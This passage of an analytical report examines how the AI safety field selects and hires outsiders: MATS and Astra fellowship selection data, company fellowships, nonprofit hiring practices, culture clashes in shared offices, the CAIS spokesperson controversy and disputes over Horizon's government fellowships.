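| Referee's workplace | Applicants with one | Share ranked | Share ranked among all others | Difference in later rating |
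|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% | +0.33 |
| Government or policy organization | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% | −0.15 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% | −0.49 |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% | 0.00 |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% | −0.33 |
| University, other science | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% | +0.52 |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% | −0.31 |

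The author concludes that government referees, among others, counted against an applicant, but the author's table shows the reverse, 12.2% against 8.3%. Streams ranked 10.4% of all applicants with at least one referee on record, and the rates for most types of referee are close to that figure. There are two exceptions. Applicants with a referee from a safety organization were ranked at nearly double the average rate, and those with a referee from an ordinary company at less than half. The outsider who fares worst is therefore someone like an engineer at a bank or a carmaker, whose boss has no connection with AI.

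Applicants who agreed with the field about AI's dangers were also more likely to succeed. MATS scored from 0 to 100 how closely each applicant's ordering of AI risks matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 15.1% of the top fifth of applicants by this score and 3.8% of the bottom fifth.

These patterns have at least three possible explanations. The favored applicants may be better researchers, they may know more about the field, or selectors may prefer people who resemble themselves.

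If MATS had lowered its bar for people with familiar referees, those people should have turned out weaker than the other fellows. Mentors later rated them slightly higher, at 7.65 against 7.31, which is some evidence against plain favoritism. The evidence is thin because it covers only 86 fellows, 32 of whom had a safety referee. The rating is also a poor measure for this question. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, it averages four marks, for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. The last two reward the very familiarity at issue, and all four are so closely correlated that a mentor's general impression probably influences them all.

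The most surprising result in the table has the same problem. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning later got lower ratings than other fellows (7.18 against 7.67). This could mean that MATS was too generous to mainstream researchers, or that those researchers knew less about AI safety and were rated lower for it.

Agreement with the reference order of risks predicted applicants' success better than exposure to the field did. The number of kinds of AI safety activity on an application hardly predicted whether a stream would rank the applicant. The analyst found a 0.525 chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher count than a randomly chosen unranked one, where 0.5 would mean the count had no predictive value. The match with the reference order scored 0.646 among all applicants and 0.612 among empirical applicants who reached the streams. The count is crude,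 since it treats a weekend course and a year of work alike. If the reference order puts catastrophe first, as MATS's purpose suggests, an expert on discrimination who puts discrimination first would score badly however much they knew.

Applicants with safety referees have an advantage most likely because they have more relevant experience, and because MATS partly defines relevance by closeness to the field. To separate these two factors, MATS could hide the referees' names and employers from half the streams and see whether the advantage disappeared.

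For now, there is a good reason not to give the referee's employer extra weight. For 59 fellows in the previous cohort, the analyst first predicted mentors' ratings from the central review scores alone, which explained 18.3% of the variation. Adding whether the fellow had a safety referee left the figure at 18.3%. The reviewers had already taken into account whatever could be learned from the referee's employer, partly through a mark for AI safety motivation. The analyst still recommends showing the referee's employer more prominently to the streams, as the easiest "is this person in the field?" indicator. This advice is odd because the program says it looks for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook.

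MATS could be more open to outsiders, because its other selection measures do not predict much either. Across three cohorts, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Coding test scores correlated with admission in three cohorts but had no relation to how mentors later rated fellows. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, which makes any selection measure look weaker than it is. Still, when the remaining candidates are this hard to tell apart, MATS gains little by choosing familiar ones over outsiders.

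The applicants have become somewhat more varied. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* implies that women's share of applicants who gave their gender rose from 24% to 31% over four cohorts. In summer 2026, 7.0% of the women and 8.3% of the men met the mentors' standard, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rejected outsiders can try again, and returning applicants do better than first-timers, mainly because more of them pass the early stages. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares rejection letters from about 20 organizations. Almost all invite people to reapply, nearly half recommend BlueDot, and many suggest doing work in public, for instance on LessWrong or the EA Forum. This is sensible advice for getting in, but it tends to draw outsiders further into the field before they reapply.

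### Astra, company fellowships and residencies

Astra is a five-month fellowship at Constellation, a Berkeley research center that houses many AI safety organizations. It pays $8,400 a month, and fellows in the empirical stream also get up to $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants complete a screening, a coding test, work tests and an interview. They need at least two referees, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* encourages them to include one from the Constellation network. This request for a connection is explicit, whereas the advantage that MATS's figures show for connected applicants may be unintended.

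Constellation's general description of the program, *Astra Fellowship*, says that applicants need no prior AI safety experience and that many of the most impactful fellows came from adjacent fields. The strategy and governance stream is much less open. In *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, Constellation says it expects the strongest applicants to have deep familiarity with catastrophic AI risks. A recruitment post for the stream welcomes mid-career people from law, policy and national security, but only if they have had meaningful exposure to AI safety, for example through another fellowship. It also seeks MATS alumni. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors on Constellation's list, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, so fellows in this stream may learn what matters in AI safety from the people who decide which projects to fund. *Astra Fellowship 2027*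 (Isaac O, 2026) advertised the next cohort in September.

The Anthropic Fellows program is formally more open and pays better. For its mid-2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for four months, or about $16,700 a month, twice Astra's stipend. Applicants need no doctorate, publications or machine learning experience, but they must be fluent in the programming language Python and motivated to reduce catastrophic risks. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic says that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity as well as computer science. It doesn't say how many came from each field, and a physicist may still have spent years in a university EA group. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, and fellows choose among them and help shape them, so newcomers bring new skills but have less room to pursue their own questions. The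 fellowship no longer covers only safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems among the tracks for January 2027.

OpenAI's first safety fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI (2026) invited applications from social scientists and privacy specialists as well as engineers, and named ethics among its priorities. The fellowship is therefore open to outsiders who would rank lower if selection put catastrophic risk first. Fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

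Applicants to the Astra, Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships all deal with the same Berkeley organization, Constellation. It manages applications and interviews for the Anthropic fellowship, provides desks for OpenAI's fellows and answers questions from OpenAI's applicants. This saves the companies work, but it gives one organization unusual influence over who gets a start in the field.

A professor or senior engineer is unlikely to leave a job for a student's stipend, and in 2026 two organizations created residencies for such people:

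| | MATS Residency | Anthropic Residency |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 to 24 months | 6 weeks to 6 months |
| Pay | $155,000 to $285,000 | Equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year |
| Outsiders it seeks | Researchers from adjacent fields such as machine learning and policy | Professors, technical founders and senior engineers, with or without a machine learning background |
| Choice of research | Residents pursue their own agenda | Anthropic's researchers outline the problems |

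MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year and wants two referees who can speak directly to the quality of an applicant's work. It also asks applicants what they would do if they did not get a place, which could help it identify people who would not otherwise enter the field. Anthropic argues that senior people from quantitative fields already know how to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing. If that is right, the MATS model makes better use of them because it lets them do both. Neither the MATS residency nor Anthropic's has results yet.

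### Where fellows go

Most fellows who report back have stayed in the field. MATS says that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. Constellation says that more than 80% of Astra's first cohort work full time in AI safety. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company.

Voluntary surveys of alumni tend to overstate how many work on alignment, because people with good news are more likely to answer. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 people, or 46%, replied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. MATS also knew of three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities,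 including two who worked on training new models at Anthropic. There may be others, because alumni who had moved to capabilities had little reason to answer the survey.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expresses doubt that more than 80% of fellows across all the advanced programs stay in the field, and predicts lower retention for short or remote programs. Many fellows are junior, and employers told MATS in interviews that they want people who can work without much supervision.

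As with BlueDot's courses, even a perfect count of fellows who go on to work in AI safety would not show what the fellowship had added. MATS has an unusually good comparison group in the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, because mentors wanted them too. If a similar share of them are working in AI safety in two years, the fellowship will mostly have picked people who would have entered the field anyway.

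In the third quarter of 2025, MATS ran another survey of its alumni and received 123 replies, from fewer than a third of them. Asked how the program had helped, 32 people credited better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Mentors often work at AI safety organizations, so a fellow who came in knowing nobody can leave with a referee at one, which only 11% of applicants had.

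## Hiring from outside and how newcomers fit in

A reference from a known safety researcher matters most when a nonprofit is filling a permanent job. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from nonprofits, think tanks, AI companies and government bodies, mostly about technical jobs. The interviewees relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. They found this more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications.

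AI safety nonprofits were short of supervisors. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, and a bigger budget doesn't change that. Nonprofits therefore look for people who can work independently almost from the start. This is hard to judge from a CV or an hour's interview, but someone who has worked beside the candidate for three months has a fair idea. A weak hire also makes the shortage worse by taking up supervisors' time.

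References from professors count for much less than references from safety researchers. The complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant", and an employer who has never hired one of those students can't tell how much the praise means. With a safety researcher, the employer can look at how earlier recommendations turned out. This puts a mainstream machine learning researcher at a disadvantage, even if the professor is honest. Some employers suggested that fellowship mentors fill in a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. That would make references easier to compare, but only for people who had already won a fellowship.

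MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, and it runs the kind of program that such cautious employers need. The explanation is still plausible, and it doesn't require favoritism. As long as supervisors are scarce and the trusted referees belong to one network, fair-minded employers will hire much the same people as employers who favor their friends.

### From vacancy to offer

Safety nonprofits also need people to run their finances, recruit staff, manage projects and talk to the press. People in the field call them generalists, although most are specialists in something other than research. In 2026 two professionals seeking such jobs asked about 20 organizations how they hire. Their first write-up draws on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Most respondents worked in field-building or governance.

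Four respondents said these jobs were most often filled through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. The sample was tiny, and the interviewers acknowledged that their initial wish to create a fellowship for generalists might have inclined them to find a need for one. They later spoke to 18 more experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven more people on the hiring side.

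A nonprofit that needs an operations manager may not look outside. Respondents described researchers who became managers out of duty, leaders who did the operations work themselves, and research managers who came from past fellowship cohorts. One said that people without an operations background ran operations at their organization, and that colleagues had to correct the results. If the nonprofit does look further, its leaders can approach someone they met at a conference, ask a departing colleague to suggest someone, or advertise.

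Job advertisements produce very uneven results. Some respondents got few applicants, or applicants who knew little about the field, while another organization received 670 applications for one job in special projects. A first look at 670 résumés takes about five and a half hours at 30 seconds each, the pace one interviewee reported, and about 56 hours at five minutes each. AI has made applications harder to sort, since applicants can now use it to produce a résumé that fits any advertisement. One recruiter spoke to candidates who could not discuss the experience listed on their résumés.

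Ben West, who wants to hire generalists, explained the appeal of referrals in a reply to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026). West wrote that calling a job "senior" deters talented young people and that asking for "highly skilled" applicants mostly tests their self-confidence, whereas trusted acquaintances will apply West's standard when they suggest someone. The drawback, West added, is that "I don't hire from outside my circle." Another reader compared the result to musical chairs, with the same people moving between the same organizations.

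A hypothetical example shows why a careful employer might accept that drawback. Suppose 600 strangers answer an advertisement, and 5% of them would do the job well. Colleagues recommend another 10 people, half of whom would do it well. Everyone takes a work test, which 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the others pass.

| | Strangers | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 600 | 10 |
| Would do the job well | 30 | 5 |
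| Good candidates who pass, on average | 24 | 4 |
| Others who pass, on average | 57 | 0.5 |
| Good candidates as a share of those who pass | 30% | 89% |

An employer who must choose now will take a referral, but the advertisement attracted six times as many good candidates who passed. If the 81 strangers who passed took a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, about 19 good candidates and 6 others would pass again, so 77% of those remaining would be good. In this example, relying on referrals saves the employer a lot of marking but means never meeting most of the good candidates.

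Respondents nearly agreed on only one part of operations hiring, which was work tests. These tests help outsiders because candidates don't need to know anyone at the organization to do well. One organization found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. But a test can also measure the wrong skills. One candidate took a test that focused on different skills from those in the job description.

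The hiring process can be very long. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with leadership and a work trial. Employers disagree about whether to shorten assessments. Some told MATS Research that even a three-month fellowship project is too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. A reader of Marais's post proposed small paid contracts for tasks such as writing a communications plan or reviewing legal templates. These might reach more outsiders, since someone with a job elsewhere may be unable to take four weeks off.

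Many employers also try to judge mission alignment before making an offer. In the second round of interviews, five of the seven people on the hiring side described questions about the events a candidate had attended, the programs they had completed and the terms they knew. These questions measure familiarity with the community, so an outsider can be strongly committed to the mission and still answer them badly.

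Some organizations would rather leave a job empty than risk the wrong hire. Seven of the candidates thought this too cautious, and the field's own beliefs about AI timelines support them. For someone who expects transformative AI within three years, an eight-month search uses up more than a fifth of the time left. A bad hire can also waste months, but few employers seem to consider what they lose while a job is empty.

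### Commitment or competence first

Hiring managers disagree about whether to look first for commitment or competence. Some argue that a committed person can learn the field on the job, while an employer can do little about someone who doesn't care. Others reply that people who apply for modestly paid jobs in an obscure field have already shown some commitment, and that screening them further for it drives away good professionals.

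BlueDot Impact spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. They did not require years of experience in AI safety, which few people have, and would accept a strong record in another field. One reason they insisted on motivation was that their organizations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of big technology companies, so someone who came for the money would soon find a better offer.

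BlueDot advises outsiders who want to show this motivation to take its own introductory course, which it says employers regard as a strong signal. It may be right, but it has an interest in promoting the course.

In their first write-up, the two professionals reported that organizations had no shared criteria for screening generalists. They also warned that hiring managers might mistake unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of commitment. For example, a hospital administrator might lie awake worrying about AI but never have heard of "scheming", while a graduate who mainly needs a job might have read LessWrong for years. A conversation full of the field's jargon would favor the graduate.

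Candidates notice what employers reward, and one professional tried describing the same experience in different ways depending on whether an organization seemed to value alignment or competence. A reader commented on Marais's post that working out which signals will persuade people from another culture is more or less a communications specialist's job. A hiring process that requires this skill will favor good communicators and may reject a better software engineer or project manager.

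The experience of Marais, a freelance web designer, shows how much effort the signals can take. She became worried about AI in late 2025 after watching a video, took an introductory EA course and decided to move into AI safety. Over about six months, she redesigned one safety organization's website and another's events page without pay. She took career advice, went to EA events and treated her paid work as a side project. Advisers told her the field needed her skills and that she should become more visible and signal her alignment. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no paid contract.

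Six months of unpaid work is good evidence of commitment, but it also requires savings. An equally committed designer with children and rent to pay might not be able to do it. One reader saw little reason to demand so much of a web designer, who is unlikely to go on to make AI more powerful. Advisers had also told Marais to write publicly. West doubted that advice and thought that someone who wants to be hired for a task should usually show that they can do it.

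Several respondents in the first round thought that a senior professional from outside the field could learn enough context for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. One described a senior person with no AI safety experience who took a job in institutional engagement, learned what was needed in weeks and made the organization much more efficient. That respondent was on the hiring side and had reason to remember a success, and nobody reported how many similar hires had gone badly.

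A reader who had run a small AI safety organization doubted that weeks would be enough without much individual mentoring. The reader thought that an employer who hires someone with little grasp of the field's strategy must either limit how far that person can rise or risk promoting them to a position where they will make bad decisions. An accountant might be happy to remain an accountant, but another organization might still see AI safety on their résumé and hire them for a role they aren't suited to.

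This argument is strongest for jobs that involve choosing between research agendas or strategies, and much weaker for administrative work such as payroll. Respondents disagreed about research managers, who do both kinds of work. One thought a good project manager without a research background would struggle, while another valued seniority more. Their organizations could settle much of this by recording how much each new employee knew about AI safety on arrival and comparing it with their performance a year later, but nobody has published such a comparison.

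The risk of overvaluing context is greatest for senior jobs. Respondents saw a shortage of people who had spent years running organizations, dealing with government or working with the public, but not of keen young generalists. These experienced people have had less reason to spend time in the founding network, and employers may also misjudge their experience. Several people told a public health worker with more than 20 years of experience, most of it in government, that former officials were too rigid for AI safety. The worker replied that public health staff constantly make decisions with too little information and money, which is close to what AI safety organizations say they want people to do.

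### Newcomers and founders in one office

In 2026 a regular at an AI safety co-working space described what happens when "rationalists" and "professionals" share a building. The rationalists had thought about AI safety since before 2022, and the professionals had arrived more recently after years in industry or government, though many people were somewhere in between. The writer, a rationalist, disagreed with what they saw as an unspoken assumption that the groups would come to understand each other simply by sharing a room.

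At a session about emotions, some people said they were terrified that everyone they loved might be dead in ten years. Others said they felt inspired by the driven and intelligent people around them. At a policy discussion of a scenario for 2040, most of the room could not take property rights in space seriously, because the idea sounded like a libertarian fantasy. The writer was nervous about sharing the post in the office's chat, since professionals might find it improper.

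This is one person's account of one office, and the replies are anecdotes too. They help show what the possible outcomes look like, but not how common they are.

Some newcomers adopt the founders' ideas, as Marais did during her EA course. Others adopt the central worry but not the culture around it. One reader had persuaded about ten academic mathematicians to take extinction risk seriously, and nearly all of them leaned toward the professional side. Someone warned this reader to avoid the LessWrong brand "like the plague" if the project was to grow. If such people became the majority, the field's culture could change a great deal while keeping the founders' priorities.

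Alternatively, newcomers may use the founders' language because the founders have the money. The post describes rationalists as controlling access to much of the funding for work on catastrophic risk, and warns that professionals might use rationalist ideas in their applications without fully believing them. Animal welfare groups had reportedly done something similar once EA donors became important. Sincere and strategic agreement look the same on a grant application. The difference appears later, when someone has to choose between the project they described and the one they think is useful. The post reports no such case.

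Insiders can also adopt professional manners, which can make it harder for the field to give honest warnings. The writer also worried that rationalists would have to translate their beliefs into professional language and lose part of the meaning. An AI policy writer whom one reader quoted had done something like this for years, speaking frankly in private chats and in tamer, more abstract terms in public, and later apologized for it.

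Newcomers can also change how an organization runs. A respondent in the first round of interviews held informal training sessions on managing people, measuring an organization's health and writing down standard procedures. The respondent reported a lot of friction but also great potential. There was plenty to improve. Another respondent had worked at a six-year-old organization that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former staff to reconstruct them.

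The post's proposals would change the professionals more than the rationalists. Rationalists would hold sessions on ideas such as "steelmanning" (stating an opponent's view in its strongest form). The writer could not think of similar sessions for professionals to teach, because their skills seemed mostly unwritten, and suggested that they tell stories from their past work instead.

A US Army officer about to retire after 20 years disagreed. Army intelligence staff, the officer wrote, routinely work out an enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, which is a kind of steelmanning. When planners analyze a mission, they separate facts from assumptions, and a good staff presents an assumption only with a plan for finding out whether it is true. The officer compared this to the "double crux", a rationalist technique for finding the factual question on which a disagreement depends.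 The Army has written all of this into its doctrine, although officers learn from experience when to ignore it. The reply is a good argument for mixing the groups, because the officer corrected a rationalist's mistake about what professionals know, although the officer was a volunteer on a forum rather than a professional colleague.

A British policy professional recommended the opposite, that "everyone should see less of each other." People who can win policy changes for the field might be less willing to help if they realized how much its culture differs from their own. It would be better to agree on an outcome and leave the professionals some freedom in how to reach it. Distance may also make daily life easier. One visitor recalled that when a London AI safety office rented space from WeWork, the landlord kept complaining that people went without shoes and napped on the shared sofas.

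Separation may therefore help with a particular bill or meeting. It does less to reduce insularity, because people who meet only to pursue an agreed outcome have few chances to question whether that outcome is right. A reader with colleagues in Australian government suggested a middle course, in which rationalists get to know officials one at a time over lunch. In larger meetings, someone at ease with professional customs would lead and bring in a technical expert for the details. The expert could still raise more speculative ideas, clearly labeled as speculative.

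Finally, some newcomers leave, and most of the accounts come from people who gave up before anyone hired them. Seven of the 18 job seekers in the second round felt that continuing was no longer sustainable. Five had focused on their own projects, such as consultancies, which may bring more independence to the field than a job would have. Most of the 18 came forward after reading that outsiders struggle to get in, so the true dropout rate could be much lower.

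### John Sherman at the Center for AI Safety

One outside hire failed publicly. In spring 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit, made John Sherman its director of public engagement and national spokesperson. Sherman had the skills the field lacked. He had worked for decades in television and video production and had won a Peabody Award. He knew nothing about AI until 2023, when he read an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*. Alarmed, he started a podcast about human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the podcast gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months.

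My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity* lists an episode from May 12, 2025, in which Sherman discussed his new role. Podcast clips surfaced in which he said that the right response to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down." Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that the center parted with him a little over two weeks after hiring him and said that the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that once people learned that companies were risking their lives, the reasonable reaction would be to shut AI down.

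None of the usual hiring worries explains this. His commitment was clear, and anyone could see his competence online. His tone was public too. The Center for AI Safety had itself published his statement that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered." In October 2024 he also released an interview with a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI, who wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people.

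The center and its new spokesperson seem to have agreed about the danger but not on how to talk about it. Sherman had adopted the founding network's starkest idea, that AI may kill everyone, and expressed it like a campaigner. Founders who hold the same belief often express it in probabilities and long essays, partly because they want researchers and officials to listen. Screening him for mission alignment would not have caught the problem, and testing his video skills would have made him look even better. They needed to settle what he could say in the center's name and what to do about the many hours he had already recorded. Nothing public shows whether they discussed this.

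Tone mattered because people in the field disagree about where its influence comes from. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, argued that Congress will respond to whichever organized groups show up, so a movement without ordinary people will get nothing. The center wanted both a mass audience and policymakers' trust, and Sherman was an excellent hire for McCoy's strategy but a dangerous one for Leicht's.

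EA Forum members disagreed about the center's decision to fire Sherman. In *dirk's quick takes*, dirk accused the center of giving in to a pressure campaign over a remark that dirk read as a prediction of how the public would react. Someone else thought the center should not have hired him if it was going to fire him for this. Another reader said the center had either bowed to pressure or not known how its own spokesperson talked, and that neither looked good. On the other side, one person argued that an advocacy group sometimes has to compromise on its message to build alliances, so Sherman might belong at a different organization. Another warned that emotionally fragile listeners might hear such remarks as encouragement.

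In November 2025, the Stop AI cofounder whom Sherman had interviewed renounced nonviolence, according to the group, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, an article by a longstanding critic of the movement, reports that Sherman removed the interview and publicly begged the man not to hurt anyone. There is no evidence that Sherman's words caused the threats, but the episode shows why a nonprofit might refuse to keep a spokesperson whose words could sound like a call to arson, even if he meant them as a prediction.

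Sherman now runs his own organizations, but the field still needs people like him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, told a crowd that there was now plenty of research on AI escaping human control and that the field needed people to explain it to everyone else.

The Center for AI Safety kept hiring outsiders too. In June 2026, the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced a president from an AI company and the appointment of a 23-year Navy veteran to lead a new institute in Washington. Six days later, the Center for AI Safety (2026) named Rochelle Nadhiri, a former communications executive at Robinhood and Meta, its head of public engagement. In her statement, she promised "clarity and urgency" and did not mention extinction. Her 20 years in corporate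 communications and public affairs make her much less likely to embarrass the center on a podcast, but it is less certain that she can reach the families Sherman was talking to.

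## Policy professionals and fellowships that place staff in government

The Center for AI Safety brought an outsider into the field when it chose a Navy veteran who already knew government to lead its Washington institute. The field's funders also pay for fellowships that place people who know technology in government offices. These fellowships send people into government rather than bringing outsiders into AI safety, and some of the fellows may have ties to the founding network.

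### Hiring people who know government

In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot helped recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy that studies AI policy. It could hire technologists and teach them how Washington works, or hire policy specialists and teach them some AI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalled that technologists with no policy experience were risky hires, and that it was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. Former officials therefore had an advantage there, unlike the public health worker whom people in AI safety had thought too rigid.

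Advocacy groups also want political credentials. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found 70% of effective altruists leaned left, which is awkward when Republicans hold the White House and both chambers of Congress.

Humans First went furthest to solve this problem. It grew out of a Center for AI Safety project and at first tried to unite left and right. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall with an associate of Trump ally Steve Bannon and an organizer from the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the January 6, 2021, rally near the White House. Kremer said that left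 and right work too differently for the original plan to succeed. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists signed the group's letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release.

Kremer is clearly an outsider. She said she took up the issue because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, and that she did not know who Dustin Moskovitz was. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, finances Open Philanthropy, which supplied early funding. Kremer also said Humans First had taken no money from him and that she was raising funds herself, but she named no donors.

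In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, claims that the EA movement has hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections as cover, while its staff, donors and agenda remain overwhelmingly Democratic.

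That count comes from an opponent, but it raises a fair question about control. Unlike a contract lobbyist, who delivers someone else's message, Kremer runs an organization. Her independence is hard to judge because many people in the founding network share her view that the government should check models before release.

### How a Horizon fellowship works

Zwetsloot's experience as a recruiter also convinced him that government was losing good technical people who had no way in. He went on to co-found the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose main fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms for 2027:

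| Level | Usual experience | Base salary | First term | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Agencies, Congress or think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, including leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Agencies, Congress or think tanks |

Applicants answer written questions, do interviews and take a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. They must know their technology, but they can be self-taught and need no policy experience. From January to March, fellows train part-time from home, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in policy.

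In April and May, fellows approach the offices they want to join. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Nearly all find a place, and most get more than one offer. Once they start, the host office directs their work and Horizon pays them.

Horizon says it has helped engineers, data scientists, historians, lawyers and doctors enter public service, but it does not say how many came from each profession or how many had earlier ties to EA. More than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, though, as with MATS, many might have done so anyway. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, provides slightly better evidence of the program's effect. Every fellow interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service.

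Horizon also helps with the first kind of hiring. Its Career Accelerator is partly for experienced policy professionals who have recently become interested in AI, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

### The dispute over Horizon's money

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the investigation. The three senators leading work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government offices. Critics feared that the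 fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now.

In his Chronicle interview the following month, Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had incubated the program and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but that he had run it independently. He said Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Its fellows, he said, had worked on subjects such as auditing AI tools for equity, and one had helped run the government's program of free COVID tests and masks. He added that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies.

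This is a good answer to the charge that the foundation gives fellows orders, but a foundation can also influence policy by choosing which experts to fund. If a donor who fears pesticides paid for twelve toxicologists to work in Congress, and nobody paid for agronomists, Congress would hear more about the dangers of pesticides than about crop yields, even if every toxicologist was honest and followed the host's instructions. To know whether something similar happened with AI, one would need to know what Horizon's fellows believed before they applied and whom they replaced, if anyone.

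Some evidence suggests that the fellows don't all think alike. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critical 2025 Washington Examiner investigation, reports that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. It also reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

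Horizon has more donors than it had in 2022. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both pass on money from individual donors, but the filings do not identify those donors, so it is impossible to tell how independent this money is of the founding network.

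The criticism has changed too. In 2023, most critics thought the fellows would help AI companies. The concern in the 2025 investigation was more that they would help effective altruists, many of whom support limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Its main example was Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying such chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow helped shape the bill. National security hawks favor export controls for their own reasons, so Banks may have supported them without the fellow's influence.

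Fellows now earn considerably more than in 2023, when the standard salary was $105,000 and Zwetsloot said he did not want to attract people who would later refuse a government salary. The new senior level pays $190,000 or more, which will test whether he can recruit experienced people who would still accept a government salary afterward.

### Programs with other paymasters

TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, seems the natural comparison to Horizon. Its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists a former cryptography architect at LinkedIn and an engineer interested in export controls, which suggests that a fellow can care about chip exports without Horizon's help. Horizon's funding complicates the comparison, though. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another funding profile, shows that Horizon has given TechCongress $240,000.

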